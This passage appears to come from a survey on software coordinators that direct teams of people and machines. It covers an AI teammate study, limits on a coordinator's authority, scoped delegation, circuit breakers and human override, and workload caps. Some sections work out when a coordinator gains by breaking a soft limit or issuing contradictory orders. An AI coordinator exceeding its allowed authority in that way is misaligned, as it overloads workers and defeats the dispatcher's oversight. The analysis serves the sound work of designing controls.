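More motivated people do not always do better work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and varied whether they expected an AI or a human to evaluate their work. Those who expected an AI produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity, whether people or a language model graded it. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, but this did not appear to explain the difference in quality. One possible explanation is that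 people expect software to reward what is easy to count. If Ana thinks C counts only deliveries, she may make more of them and take less care over where she leaves the boxes.

The way an employer presents the software can matter too. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) measured how competent and fair participants thought their manager was, before and after they received or missed an award, and found that gender bias extended to the AI managers. Giving an agent a human name and a job title may therefore affect how people judge its decisions.

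The managers in the Minecraft experiment and the evaluators in the online task judged people's work but did not tell them what to do next, so these experiments are much less informative about orders than about penalties and ratings.

### An agent among colleagues

Orders, or something close to them, were a main source of friction when a large technology company put an AI agent into its teams. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied the agent, called Team Agent, which more than 20 teams used over five months. It joined group chats and shared documents, and could schedule meetings, file bug reports and comment on people's tone without being asked.

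In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, for an average of 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the rest were researchers and program or product managers. Some had used the agent for a week and others for five months. The interviewers did not help develop the agent, though its developers are among the paper's co-authors. The researchers deliberately included some users with good opinions of the agent and some with bad ones, so the interviews show what kinds of reaction occurred but not how common each was.

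Team Agent had no authority to bind or penalise anyone, but people still argued about rank. One participant said that some people disliked "getting told what to do by an agent", and another said that people did not want it to babysit them. Several described the agent as an intern, an apprentice or a new hire, which ranked it below them.

Other participants wanted more direction from it. One said that a good program manager challenges people, and that the agent should too. Another wanted it to nudge colleagues who had left tasks open. Some participants had mixed views. The one who reported that people disliked being told what to do also spoke well of a message received from the agent about work that had drifted from the team's plan. The one who mentioned babysitting also wanted to be challenged.

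People's reactions seem to depend largely on what the agent is correcting. Participants objected more strongly to an agent judging how someone behaves than to one reminding them of an agreed plan. One insisted that feedback on people was a manager's job and should never be an agent's. Another welcomed career advice from senior colleagues but would have strongly disliked it from software. However, one manager thought that an agent might usefully criticise a manager's behaviour when nobody else dared to.

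The software's competence probably matters as well. In the Lego experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, people were happy to let a robot schedule the work, and the robot had accurate timings for every task. Team Agent often lacked facts that the people on its team took for granted. It tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports, and one morning developers found that it had left many comments about supposed contradictions between documents, when many of those documents were just older versions.

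Even a suggestion could put people under some obligation, if only to make an awkward refusal. Team Agent could not formally require anyone to attend a meeting, but it sometimes proposed one when colleagues were having a lively discussion. One participant complained that somebody then had to decline a meeting with a colleague, even though neither of them had wanted it.

People also found ways to avoid the agent. Some felt that it was watching them, and one felt a need to be "super positive all the time" after it had commented on people's tone. Others moved private chat or conversations about hiring to places where the agent could not read them. Such avoidance could be worse for a coordinator than open refusal. If Ana and Ben dislike C's comments and so agree on a change of route by phone, C will keep planning around the old route.

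An agent's activity can also mislead people. One participant noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues stopped offering any because they assumed somebody was dealing with the problem. In a relief team, C would need to say whether it had assigned a person to a problem or only acknowledged the message.

These findings all come from interviews, and Qadri and colleagues did not measure whether teams used their chats less or worked more slowly. Employees of a technology company may also be unusually willing to experiment with AI. Warehouse workers and drivers may have less freedom to ignore the software or talk elsewhere.

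Participants who had some say in the agent's introduction were more patient with its mistakes, while one who felt it had been forced on the team resented nearly everything it did. Several thought an agent should start with easy tasks and get more freedom only after doing them well, as a junior employee would. Although teams could formally control whom the agent messaged privately, one participant could not remember anyone agreeing to receive its messages.

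## How can a coordinator's own authority be limited?

C needs stricter limits than Team Agent did, because C can give people duties and take away their points. Dybalova's design for group norms allows for such limits. Under it, a team plan must fulfil the team's duty and stay within a higher set of norms that binds the coordinator.

Ana and Ben can make up to 18 deliveries each and the vehicles up to 12 each, so C can assign exactly 54 deliveries in 84 ways. Suppose the dispatcher requires C to give each vehicle a 30-minute charging stop. Each vehicle can then make only 11 deliveries, and 35 plans remain. If the stop is 90 minutes, the only remaining plan has Ana and Ben driving without a break. If it is two hours, C cannot reach 54 at all. A limit that protects one member can put pressure on another, so a principal should check which plans a new limit leaves open before adopting it.

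### Void orders and punishable orders

Suppose a coordinator, C, may order only deliveries and routes, but it orders Ana to repair a roof. The team's rules could make the order void, so that Ana has no duty to repair the roof. C would then lack the power to impose that duty, which Hohfeld calls a disability. Alternatively, the rules could penalise C for giving the order but leave its power intact, so that Ana would still have to repair the roof.

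Noriega and colleagues mention a model called OCeAN that keeps these two kinds of limit apart to avoid confusion. The difference matters for every kind of limit that the dispatcher might place on C:

| What the rule bounds | Limit on C | If an excess order is void | If an excess order is punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Deliveries and routes only | Ana need not repair the roof | Ana must repair the roof, and C pays |
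| Persons | Ana, Ben, D1 and D2 only | A volunteer from the next town can ignore C | The volunteer must obey, and C pays |
| Number of orders | Two route changes per driver per hour | Ana can ignore a third change | Ana must change again, and C pays |
| Size of penalty | 300 points | Ana loses no more than 300 | Ana loses 500, and C pays |
| Duration | Six hours | Ana can ignore an order after the shift | Ana must make the late delivery, and C pays |
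| Power to delegate | No deputies | D1 can ignore Ben if C appoints him | D1 must obey Ben, and C pays |

A team that limits the size of penalties also has to decide how much of an excessive penalty is void. If C deducts 500 points under a 300-point limit, the team could cancel the whole penalty or only the 200 points above the limit. Cancelling all of it gives C a stronger reason to respect the limit, but a member who broke a norm then loses nothing.

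Making excess orders void protects members better than penalising C, provided members can recognise a void order. Ana can tell from the order itself that it concerns a roof or that it arrived after the shift, and she can count her own route changes. But if the limit were 40 changes for the whole team, she could not know whether hers was the 41st. She would risk obeying a void order or ignoring a valid one. A penalty on C works better here because the count is needed only in the system that keeps it.

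Penalties also suit limits that C should sometimes exceed. If a dam is about to burst, a third change of route within the hour may save Ana's life, so that order should not be void.

Making an order void has less effect on a person than on a program. A program such as D1 can check C's powers and discard the order, but a person such as Ana may be driving and simply do what the message says. It is safer if the system never delivers void orders to people. A penalty restrains C only if C's program takes points into account when it makes choices, or if the principal pays the penalty and can change the program.

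### The one-colour rule

Dybalova limited the coordinators in Colored Trails by both regimentation and enforcement. They could only pick norms from a menu, which is regimentation. A rule also forbade them to place more than one colour rule on any player. This is enforcement, because the software let a coordinator issue a second colour rule, which the player had to follow, but the coordinator lost 300 points for it.

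A coordinator that calculates will sometimes break this limit. Suppose it alone bears the team's 700-point penalty for failing to surround the goal, and an extra colour rule lowers the risk of failure by Δ. Breaking the limit pays if

700Δ > 300, or Δ > 3/7 ≈ 0.43

The extra rule has to cut the risk of missing the goal by about 43 percentage points. Teams in Study I missed the goal in 57.5% of games, so the rule would have to bring a risk that high below about 15%. Few colour rules could do that, though one might if the team were short of blue chips and a player was about to waste the last one. If each further rule deducts another 300 points, two extra rules have to cut the risk by 86 percentage points. Three would deduct 900 points, more than the coordinator could ever save.

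The result depends on how much of the team's penalty the coordinator bears. If its share is w, the condition becomes 700wΔ > 300. With an even split among four players, the coordinator can save at most 175 points, so it never gains by breaking the limit. In Dybalova's program, the penalty normally fell on the members who had missed their duties. A coordinator that had met its own duty would have had no points to gain by adding rules.

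A coordinator that loses nothing when the team fails has no reason to exceed the limit, even when the team badly needs it to. To make the coordinator properly weigh the benefit of an extra rule against its harm, the principal would have to make it bear the full loss when the team fails, and set the penalty for the rule at roughly the harm it does to the player.

The limit also left gaps. Coordinators chose the penalty for each colour rule, and the game's rules didn't cap it. Coordinators could also give contradictory orders from the menu. Participants in Study I often said they had felt no need for the extra powers, so the game is weak evidence about whether the limit would restrain a coordinator that wanted to use them.

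Capping the size of penalties would not be enough to make them fair, either. Because the coordinator chooses how to divide a team penalty, Dybalova thinks the system must ensure that the coordinator doesn't favour or disadvantage particular members. Even with a 300-point maximum, C could always excuse Ben and never Ana.

Dybalova would like later systems to let coordinators write their own rules, but warns that somebody will then have to stop them from creating arbitrary ones. Rules about rules might do this, whereas a menu would prevent coordinators from writing any new rules. Noriega and colleagues describe systems in which the designer specifies beforehand which changes to the norms are possible and under what conditions. For example, C might be free to write any rule about routes, as long as the rule has a deadline and a penalty of no more than 300 points. They point out the drawback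 that the designer has to anticipate every change the system may need.

### Policies and work agreements

KAoS is a system that governs teams of people, robots and other software through policies, which are enforceable constraints on actions that a machine can carry out. Some policies permit or forbid an action, while others require it or waive the requirement. In *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies* (2010), van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues define a leader's position with four of them:

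- The leader should take on the team's collective obligations as its own.
- Members should tell the leader when something triggers a collective obligation.
- The leader may ask members to perform actions.
- The leader may create plans.

None of these policies obliges a member to do what the leader asks. In the researchers' test scenario, the members complied because their own programs carried out requests. In a team whose members complied less readily, the leader would have permission to ask but no institutional power.

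The right to create plans is powerful because a plan adds a counts-as rule to the team's shared vocabulary. For example, when an astronaut's spacesuit fails, the leader can decide that bringing him to the habitat and nursing him there counts as ensuring his safety. Anyone with a duty to ensure safety can then fulfil it by following the plan. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore think this right needs an explicit policy and should belong to the leader.

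Two optional policies restrict the leader further. One forbids it to let members coordinate the steps of a plan among themselves, and the other forbids it to address a request to the whole team. The researchers tried both in a simulated Mars mission with five astronauts and two rovers, all played by programs. With both restrictions on, the appointed leader, Herman, asked one member at a time and waited for each to finish before asking the next. With both off and no leader appointed, another member, Anne, took over, sent every request to the whole team and told the members what order to act in. The restrictions on Herman made the team more dependent on him, so limiting what a coordinator may do does not always give members more freedom.

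KAoS enforces policies through guards, which are programs on each platform that check actions against the rules. This is closer to regimentation than to a fine, though a guard cannot stop a person from acting. In the Mars simulation, enforcement also depended on the agents' own code, which consulted the guard and did not take actions the guard reported as banned. An agent that skipped this check would have been unrestrained.

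In a later paper on military teams, van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) compare policies to laws, because a policy applies to a whole group, and work agreements to contracts, because each one holds between two parties. One party proposes an agreement, and the other may reject it. Once both have accepted, the party that took on the duty must fulfil it whenever the stated condition arises. The parties can usually cancel the agreement, subject to any overriding rules.

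The example work agreements mostly restrict machines. One forbids a drone from flying over a village. The same format could bind a coordinator, so that C could promise Ana not to send her over the east bridge after dark. This would protect her only if C could not cancel the agreement at dusk. And if Ana could lose next week's shifts by refusing an agreement that C proposed, her consent would not really be voluntary. Limits that every member needs therefore belong in a policy, which nobody has to negotiate, while agreements suit individual arrangements.

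Van Diggelen and colleagues also want orders to software to be "soft", meaning that the software can answer back before acting. A drone ordered to fly back might report that its battery is too low, propose an alternative if the flight would expose it to enemy fire, or ask which of two orders comes first. They admit that defining exactly what such an order means remains a challenge, but the right to answer back is a useful limit on any coordinator.

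### Checking orders before release

A system can catch some contradictory orders before anyone receives them. In KAoS, a central directory checks each new policy for conflicts before sending it to the guards. If two conflicting policies still apply at the same time, the one with the higher priority takes precedence. Limits on C should therefore have a higher priority than C's own orders, or C could escape a limit by issuing an order that contradicts it.

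The easiest contradiction to find is between an order to do something and a ban on doing it, such as "Go to Mill Street" and "Keep out of Mill Street". Other conflicts depend on facts. Suppose C orders Ana to bring insulin to the school and blankets to the hospital, both within 30 minutes. Each delivery takes 20 minutes, so she has time for only one. A program can detect this conflict only if it has data on how long deliveries take. Noriega and colleagues recommend testing for contradictory norms before a system runs, but note that conflicts involving times are hard to find in advance, so the system usually has to deal with them as they arise.

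These checks would have saved the players of Colored Trails a lot of annoyance. But they only detect orders that a member cannot obey together, so they don't catch a foolish order that is consistent with all the others.

### Credentials with a limited scope

Recent work on limiting authority mostly concerns agents built on language models, which act through tools such as mail systems and databases and can pass tasks on to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that delegation be both explicit and scoped. Delegation is explicit when it produces a record, such as a digital token, and implicit when a system infers authority from an instruction or the context. An agent can reuse unscoped authority for any task, but a scope can restrict the resources, the operations and their details, the time, the purpose and any further delegation.

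Suppose the dispatcher lets C appoint one deputy, and C gives Ben part of its authority:

| | Subject matter | Persons | Ends at | Further delegations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Deliveries and routes | Ana, Ben, D1, D2 | 6:00 | 1 |
| Ben | Routes | D1, D2 | 3:00 | 0 |

Let S be the set of orders that C may give, t the time at which its authority ends, and n the number of further delegations allowed. With a prime (′) marking Ben's terms, the delegation is valid if

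S′ ⊆ S, t′ ≤ t and n′ ≤ n − 1

Ben's authority is narrower than C's in every respect, and he cannot pass it on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes using cryptography to stop anyone from widening permissions when they pass them on. If Ben tried to give D1 a new delivery, D1 could see that Ben's credential covers only routes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions a system for sharing health records that enforces a maximum depth of delegation at each step.

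Subject matter is harder to compare than times and numbers. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, a system can check that one scope is narrower than another only if it has an ordering of scopes by meaning, and each field needs its own ordering. "Deliver insulin" is plainly narrower than "make deliveries", but somebody has to decide whether "wait at the school" comes under "routes". The paper also allows for conditional delegation, in which authority applies only in certain circumstances. For example, Ben's authority might apply only while C is offline.

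*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that systems may need "meta-permissions", which govern which permissions a particular agent may grant to others, because an agent that is good at a task may not know enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. For example, C might plan routes extremely well but be a poor judge of who should be its deputy.

The same paper proposes circuit breakers, which immediately cancel credentials along the whole chain of delegation if an agent's reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. This would quickly stop a coordinator that had gone wrong. But a false alarm would leave all four members without orders, so they would need a standing instruction, such as to finish the current delivery and return to the depot.

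Cancelling a whole chain can also remove authority that someone has from another source. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* cites a system called VERA, which preserves access to a shared agent as long as one independent line of authority remains. Under that rule, if a hospital had separately authorised Ben to direct D2, he would keep that authority after the dispatcher dismissed C.

Scoped credentials are probably the best available way to limit what C can give orders about, which members it can direct, how long its authority lasts and its power to delegate, at least where the receiving software checks the credentials. They do much less to prevent poor orders within the scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an agent can misuse valid authority if that authority is too broad or if context gets lost between steps. In some systems a language model may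 also choose the scope, in which case the limit is no more reliable than the model's judgment.

### Limits that members hold

The dispatcher or the system's designer sets all the limits described so far. Ana and Ben could also limit the coordinator's authority themselves, if its orders needed their consent or if they could appeal against orders or replace the coordinator.

Requiring consent for every order would restrain C the most, but C could then only make suggestions. The team could instead require consent only for unusual orders, such as an order to drive after dark.

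Appeals should go to someone other than C, so that C doesn't judge its own conduct. The team can suspend a deduction with almost no harm while the dispatcher considers an appeal against the penalty. Suspending an order is more harmful. If Ana's duty to bring insulin lapsed whenever she appealed, she could block any urgent order by objecting to it. The duty should probably continue during the appeal unless she reports a danger. Some laws require human review of certain automated decisions.

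Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote KAoS policies for replacing an absent leader. If something triggers a collective obligation and nobody is in charge, a member who can fulfil it should take the lead. The directory accepts the first member to register as leader and refuses anyone else while a leader is available, so the team never has two leaders at once. These policies work well when a coordinator has crashed, but they provide no way to replace a bad one that is still running.

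To limit a coordinator's authority, members need the power to dismiss it. In the relief team, a majority for dismissing C would have to include at least one vehicle, and D1 would vote as its owner programmed it to. A better rule might let Ana and Ben jointly suspend C until the dispatcher responds.

The best-known evidence about rules that members make for themselves comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that characterised the arrangements that lasted. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, one principle is that most people affected by the rules belong to the group that can change them, and another is that the monitors are users themselves or are at least partly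 accountable to the users. A third principle is graduated sanctions, meaning light penalties for a first or minor breach and heavier ones for repeated or serious breaches.

In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), a revised version of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom describes laboratory experiments in which anonymous participants took too much from a shared resource when they could not communicate. Letting them talk was enough to reduce this overuse and raise their joint earnings. She also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world, which challenge the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

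Graduated sanctions limit the coordinator as well as deterring the member. Suppose the relief team has four levels of penalty, which are a warning, a loss of 50 points, a loss of 150 points and removal from the shift. The rules could give C the power to impose level n on a member only if

the member's current level = n − 1

C could not remove Ana for her first mistake, because she would be at level 0 and removal is level 4. Any attempt would be void. If she won an appeal, her level would fall by one.

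Software can apply rules like these. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis expressed six of Ostrom's eight principles as logical rules that a program can run. The rules were meant for systems whose members compete for scarce resources and make errors, deliberately or by accident. They argue that in such systems a lasting method of dividing resources matters more than an optimal division. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. Those members were programs, so the simulations don't show whether people would find the rules fair or bother to use them.

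Ostrom's principles also fit some mixed teams better than others. Farmers who share an irrigation system depend on the water and expect to share it for years, so they have good reason to put effort into its rules. Ana and Ben have little time for discussion and may work together for only one shift, towards a goal the dispatcher set. Between shifts, though, they could sensibly revise rules that mainly affect the members, such as how C shares out the refrigerated box.

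### When the software knows more than its supervisor

The other limits may still be needed even though the dispatcher can overrule C at any time. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave a reason in "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A supervisor who has the right to decide but knows little will tend to approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, because the alternative is to choose blindly or do nothing.

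In their model, the supervisor learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. If the supervisor is informed, she decides. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves its proposal. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the dispatcher knows enough to judge one order in five, and C is well informed about nine in ten. C then determines the outcome of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of orders, although the dispatcher could have overruled C on all of them.

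The model also suggests why she might not try harder. Let B be the benefit of the best option, and α the fraction of B that she can expect when C chooses. Each unit of increase in E is worth

(1 − αe) × B

If α is 0.9, this is 0.55B when C is well informed half the time and 0.19B when C is well informed nine times out of ten. As the software improves, a sensible supervisor spends less effort on checking it, so C gains real authority even though nobody decided to give it more.

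In the original model, close supervision has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects the supervisor to overrule him puts less effort into finding good options. This matters less with C, since overruling a program need not reduce its effort. The dispatcher can at least check C's orders without this drawback, while checking Ben's might discourage him.

A defender of human override can reply that the dispatcher is often right to approve C's proposals. If C knows more than she does and has the same aims, its orders will usually be better than hers, which is also why C could pass Raz's test. The objection then applies only when C is mistaken or is pursuing something slightly different from what she wants, such as a high delivery count. But override is meant for these cases, and she may not recognise them.

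A stronger reply is that she can use her formal authority without judging each proposal. For example, she can forbid C to use Mill Street after dark even if she doesn't know whether it is the quickest route. She can also get information from the members.

She can also examine a few orders thoroughly. If each delivery needs one order, C issues one about every seven minutes, and spending five minutes investigating each of the 54 would take her four and a half hours. Investigating six picked at random would take half an hour. If nine of the 54 were bad, and she could recognise a bad one after looking into it, she would have a 68% chance of finding at least one. If only one were bad, her chance would be 11%. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover a recurring fault, after which she can narrow C's powers or dismiss C. They give little protection against a single dangerous order, which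 somebody has to stop before Ana acts on it.

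## What keeps a software coordinator from overloading people?

Random checks of C's orders are unlikely to reveal overload, because each order may be reasonable on its own. An order to deliver to the school looks the same whether it is Ana's first or her sixteenth in a row, but sixteen deliveries may leave her too tired to drive safely.

A software coordinator can overload people without anyone meaning harm. Suppose the coordinator, C, looks for the plan that completes 54 deliveries soonest. It gives Ana and Ben 16 each and the vehicles 11 each, so the team finishes in five and a half hours. Ana and Ben get no rest until the end of the shift, too late to make their driving safer. C's calculation includes delivery times and a target but not fatigue, so it counts any earlier break as unused capacity.

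Software can also issue orders faster than people can read them. If C recalculates the routes every minute, it might find a slightly better one for Ana ten times an hour. If she needs a minute to pull over and read each message, she loses ten minutes an hour, which is half a delivery. C should send a new route only if it saves her more than that minute. Even then, a steady stream of messages could wear her down, as the ticking clock did to players of Colored Trails.

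### Hard and soft caps

A workload cap is a fixed bound on the work, duties or requests that a coordinator may place on one person in a given time. Suppose the dispatcher decides that people may work only 45 minutes in each hour. Over six hours, Ana and Ben each have 270 working minutes, enough for 13 deliveries. The vehicles can make 12 each, so the most the team can deliver is

2 × 13 + 2 × 12 = 50

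This is four short of the target. The figure of 13 assumes Ana can take a break halfway through a delivery. If each delivery had to fit inside one 45-minute stretch, she could make only two an hour, and the team would be six short. A cap on the whole shift would avoid this problem, but C could then leave all of Ana's rest until the end of the shift.

Under a hard cap, C cannot assign a fourteenth delivery to either person. It has to tell the dispatcher that the target is out of reach, and she can then decide what to do. If she extends the shift by half an hour, each member can make one more delivery and the team reaches 54. If she allows 50 minutes of work in each hour, Ana and Ben can make 15 each, which also just meets the target. She could also find another driver or accept the loss of the bonus. Without the cap, Ana and Ben would cover the shortfall by going without rest, and she might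 never learn that she had set the target too high.

Under a soft cap, C can exceed the limit but loses w points for each extra delivery. Four extra deliveries cost 4w points and save the 600-point bonus, so C gains by breaking the cap whenever

4w < 600, or w < 150

This assumes that C's program counts both the charge and the bonus. The charge needed to make the cap hold depends on how far short the team would otherwise fall:

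| Deliveries short of the target | Charge per extra delivery at which C stops gaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 600 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 4 | 150 |
| 6 | 100 |

A soft cap is therefore weakest when the team is close to its target. That may be acceptable once, since one more trip is a small burden. But if the dispatcher regularly sets targets one or two deliveries too high, C will break the cap on every shift.

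A flat charge is also the same no matter who does the extra work. C loses 4w whether Ana and Ben make two extra deliveries each or Ana makes all four, which would leave her 20 minutes of rest in six hours. The charge could instead rise with each extra delivery by the same person, from w to 2w, 3w and 4w. C would then lose 6w if it divided the work evenly and 10w if it gave it all to Ana, so the charge would favor an even split.

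A hard cap seems better for rest that protects people's safety. A soft cap lets enough bonus points outweigh Ana's fatigue, and the team would keep the points while she took the risk. Because the last four deliveries might be insulin, the dispatcher could have the power to lift the cap in an emergency, after asking Ana and Ben whether they are fit to continue. C should not have that power, because a missed target would always look like a reason to use it.

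### Requests from several agents

Several programs can also overload a person together, even if each asks for very little. Suppose Ben spends a day at the depot answering questions from software agents that manage stock, repairs, routes and so on. He can handle six requests an hour. Five agents each send him one an hour, which leaves him ten minutes free.

The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time between the arrival of a request and its completion:

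W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests Ben can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Requests arriving per hour | Ben's unused minutes per hour | Average time to complete a request | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 2 hours | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Giving Ben one more request every two hours would double the delay, and giving him one more every hour would mean that he never catches up. A program that counts unused minutes as free capacity would still conclude that he has time for a sixth request every hour. None of the agents would notice the cause of the delay, because each gives him only ten minutes of work an hour.

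The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that Ben takes requests one at a time in order of arrival and that nobody withdraws a request. It gives a long-run average, so if Ben starts a six-hour shift with no backlog, his delays will be shorter than the table suggests. Evenly spaced requests would also shorten them, while bursts would lengthen them, and bursts are likely if all five agents react to the same rise in the river. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly delays grow as spare time disappears than for predicting Ben's delays on a given afternoon.

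A cap on requests has to count all the agents together. If each agent has its own limit of one request an hour, adding a sixth agent can overload Ben without any agent exceeding its limit. One solution is to send all requests through a single program that releases them at a rate he can manage. This doesn't get them answered sooner, because they wait in the program instead of in his inbox. But the program can merge duplicates, drop questions that no longer matter and send some to a colleague, and Ben doesn't have 11 open questions in front of him.

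### Checks before an order goes out

A limit on simultaneous duties works similarly for orders. If Ana may have only two open deliveries, C has to hold back the rest, and it can later give them to Ben without withdrawing any orders from Ana. The limit should cover the size of duties as well as their number. Otherwise, C could order her to "supply every shelter on the east bank" and count it as a single duty.

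C can also check whether a person has time for all their duties together. A set of duties is feasible if, for every deadline,

work due by the deadline ≤ working time available before it

Suppose that at 1:00 Ana has three deliveries to make, each taking 20 minutes, and a break from 1:45 to 2:00:

| Delivery | Deadline | Total work due by then | Time available without the break | Time available with the break |
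|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1:30 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Blankets | 1:50 | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Water | 2:00 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

Each delivery would pass if C checked it alone, but Ana can make them all on time only if she gives up her break, so C should not send her the water order with that deadline. The test works if she can begin any of the deliveries straight away and does the most urgent first. It is only as accurate as C's time estimates. If C plans with average times, Ana will be late whenever traffic is a little worse than usual, so C should use a time that, say, nine trips in ten don't exceed. At 25 minutes per trip, she would already be late with the blankets.

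The check also makes penalties fairer. Without it, C could deduct points from Ana for missing a deadline that nobody could have met.

Batching means holding back messages and sending several together. C could save everything that isn't urgent until Ana finishes a delivery, so that she reads it while parked. On 20-minute trips, a message would wait ten minutes on average. Batching reduces interruptions, and it also reduces the work if similar requests are quicker to handle together. If it let Ben handle seven requests an hour instead of six, then with 5.5 arriving an hour, the average time per request would fall from two hours to 40 minutes, plus the time each request waited for its batch. Senders should not decide what counts as urgent, because they may soon mark everything urgent.

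### Asking for consent

A person could also decide in advance what software may ask of them. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software runs a project and calls on a person when it needs one, much as it would call on a search engine, except that the person may refuse or negotiate. A profile records the person's abilities, knowledge and authority, which covers the decisions they want to approve and the information they are willing to share.

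The researchers tested this with 32 people, half planning trips and half outlining stories. Everyone did one 15-minute task with this system and another with an ordinary assistant that they directed themselves. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The story writers reported less mental effort when the software led, with an average rating of 71 compared with 88 (p = 0.016). The trip planners' effort also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.08). Results on both tasks were better when the software led. In interviews, participants said they had spent less time managing it.

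Being directed can therefore be less tiring than directing, at least for 15 minutes and with nobody else making requests. But the system does little to prevent overload, because it calls on people when it needs their judgment, information or approval, however busy they are. If 20 agents used the same profile, all 20 could call on that person at once. The profile would need a limit on requests per hour, and people would need a way to decline a request when it arrives, because someone who agreed yesterday to answer questions may now be driving.

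### Measuring workload

Caps based on minutes or requests don't account for some deliveries being more tiring than others. With workload scales, people report how demanding a task was. The best known is NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale becomes its weight.

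Suppose Ana fills one in after a hard shift:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Physical demand | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 | 120 |

Her workload score is 1,040/15, or about 69. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 60. The separate ratings may be more useful to the dispatcher than either score, since they suggest that Ana needs later deadlines more than lighter boxes.

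No particular score marks the point where work becomes harmful, so it is safest to compare the same person's scores on different days. People complete the questionnaire too late for it to help with the shift it describes, and filling it in during the shift would add to their load. Tang and colleagues instead used the Rating Scale Mental Effort, which requires only one answer. Ana may not answer honestly on either scale if she thinks a high score will mean fewer shifts for her.

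Sensors could help a software coordinator estimate whether a worker, Ana, is overloaded without asking her. A wristband can measure heart rate and sweat, which tend to rise with stress but also with physical effort and heat. Suppose Ana is overloaded 10% of the time, and the sensor detects 80% of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the others. The alarm will then sound 26% of the time, and fewer than one in three alarms will be correct.

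The wristband would greatly reduce her privacy by giving her employer a continuous record of her body, which might reveal an illness or a pregnancy and could influence decisions about her shifts. According to the OECD survey of employers, European firms are less likely to monitor workers' health information, location or conversations than their working time or speed. The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes and consultation with workers could all contribute to this difference.

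A wristband could limit the harm by processing the data itself and sending C only the word "pause". But C already has a record of how many orders Ana has open and when she last had a break, so it could cap her workload without any new data about her. A button that lets her ask for a pause would catch many of the cases the cap misses. Sensors seem justified mainly when people can't tell they are in danger, as when a driver is falling asleep.

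### Pace and injury in warehouses

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Of those whose firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, but the survey doesn't show whether the safeguards worked. Managers may also know less than workers about how tiring the work is.

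In a large survey of Swedish warehouse workers, those under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy and a greater workload, according to a summary by FEPS, a centre-left European think tank. Busy warehouses may use more of this software, so the survey cannot show that the software caused the workload.

The most detailed evidence on pace concerns Amazon, which disputes it. In its robotic warehouses, machines bring containers of goods to each worker's station, often one straight after another. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, draws on 135 interviews and 285 documents from the company. Some of the documents describe two internal studies, Project Soteria and Project Elderwand.

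Soteria examined 42 factors in 2020 and found that the risk of injury rose with the speed of work. In some warehouses, a worker's risk doubled after a first written warning for being slow. Amazon had suspended these warnings in March 2020, and the analysts thought this had helped reduce injuries. They also estimated that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off made an average full-time worker 15% less likely to report an injury. Amazon's leaders rejected proposals to keep the suspension and to test more time off, and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity.

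Another internal team, Core AI, later analysed data from the project and reached the opposite conclusion. Workers handling 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those handling 100, and the team suggested that some people were both slower and more prone to injury. But the team could not follow individuals over time, and it acknowledged that some people may have slowed down because they were already hurt. It also lacked data on how fast each worker was supposed to go.

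Soteria's result on warnings has a similar weakness. Amazon warned its slowest workers, and some of them may have been slow because they were in pain, so injuries could follow warnings even if the warnings did no harm. The suspension also coincided with unlimited unpaid leave and other changes early in the pandemic. Neither analysis establishes how much of the risk comes from speed itself.

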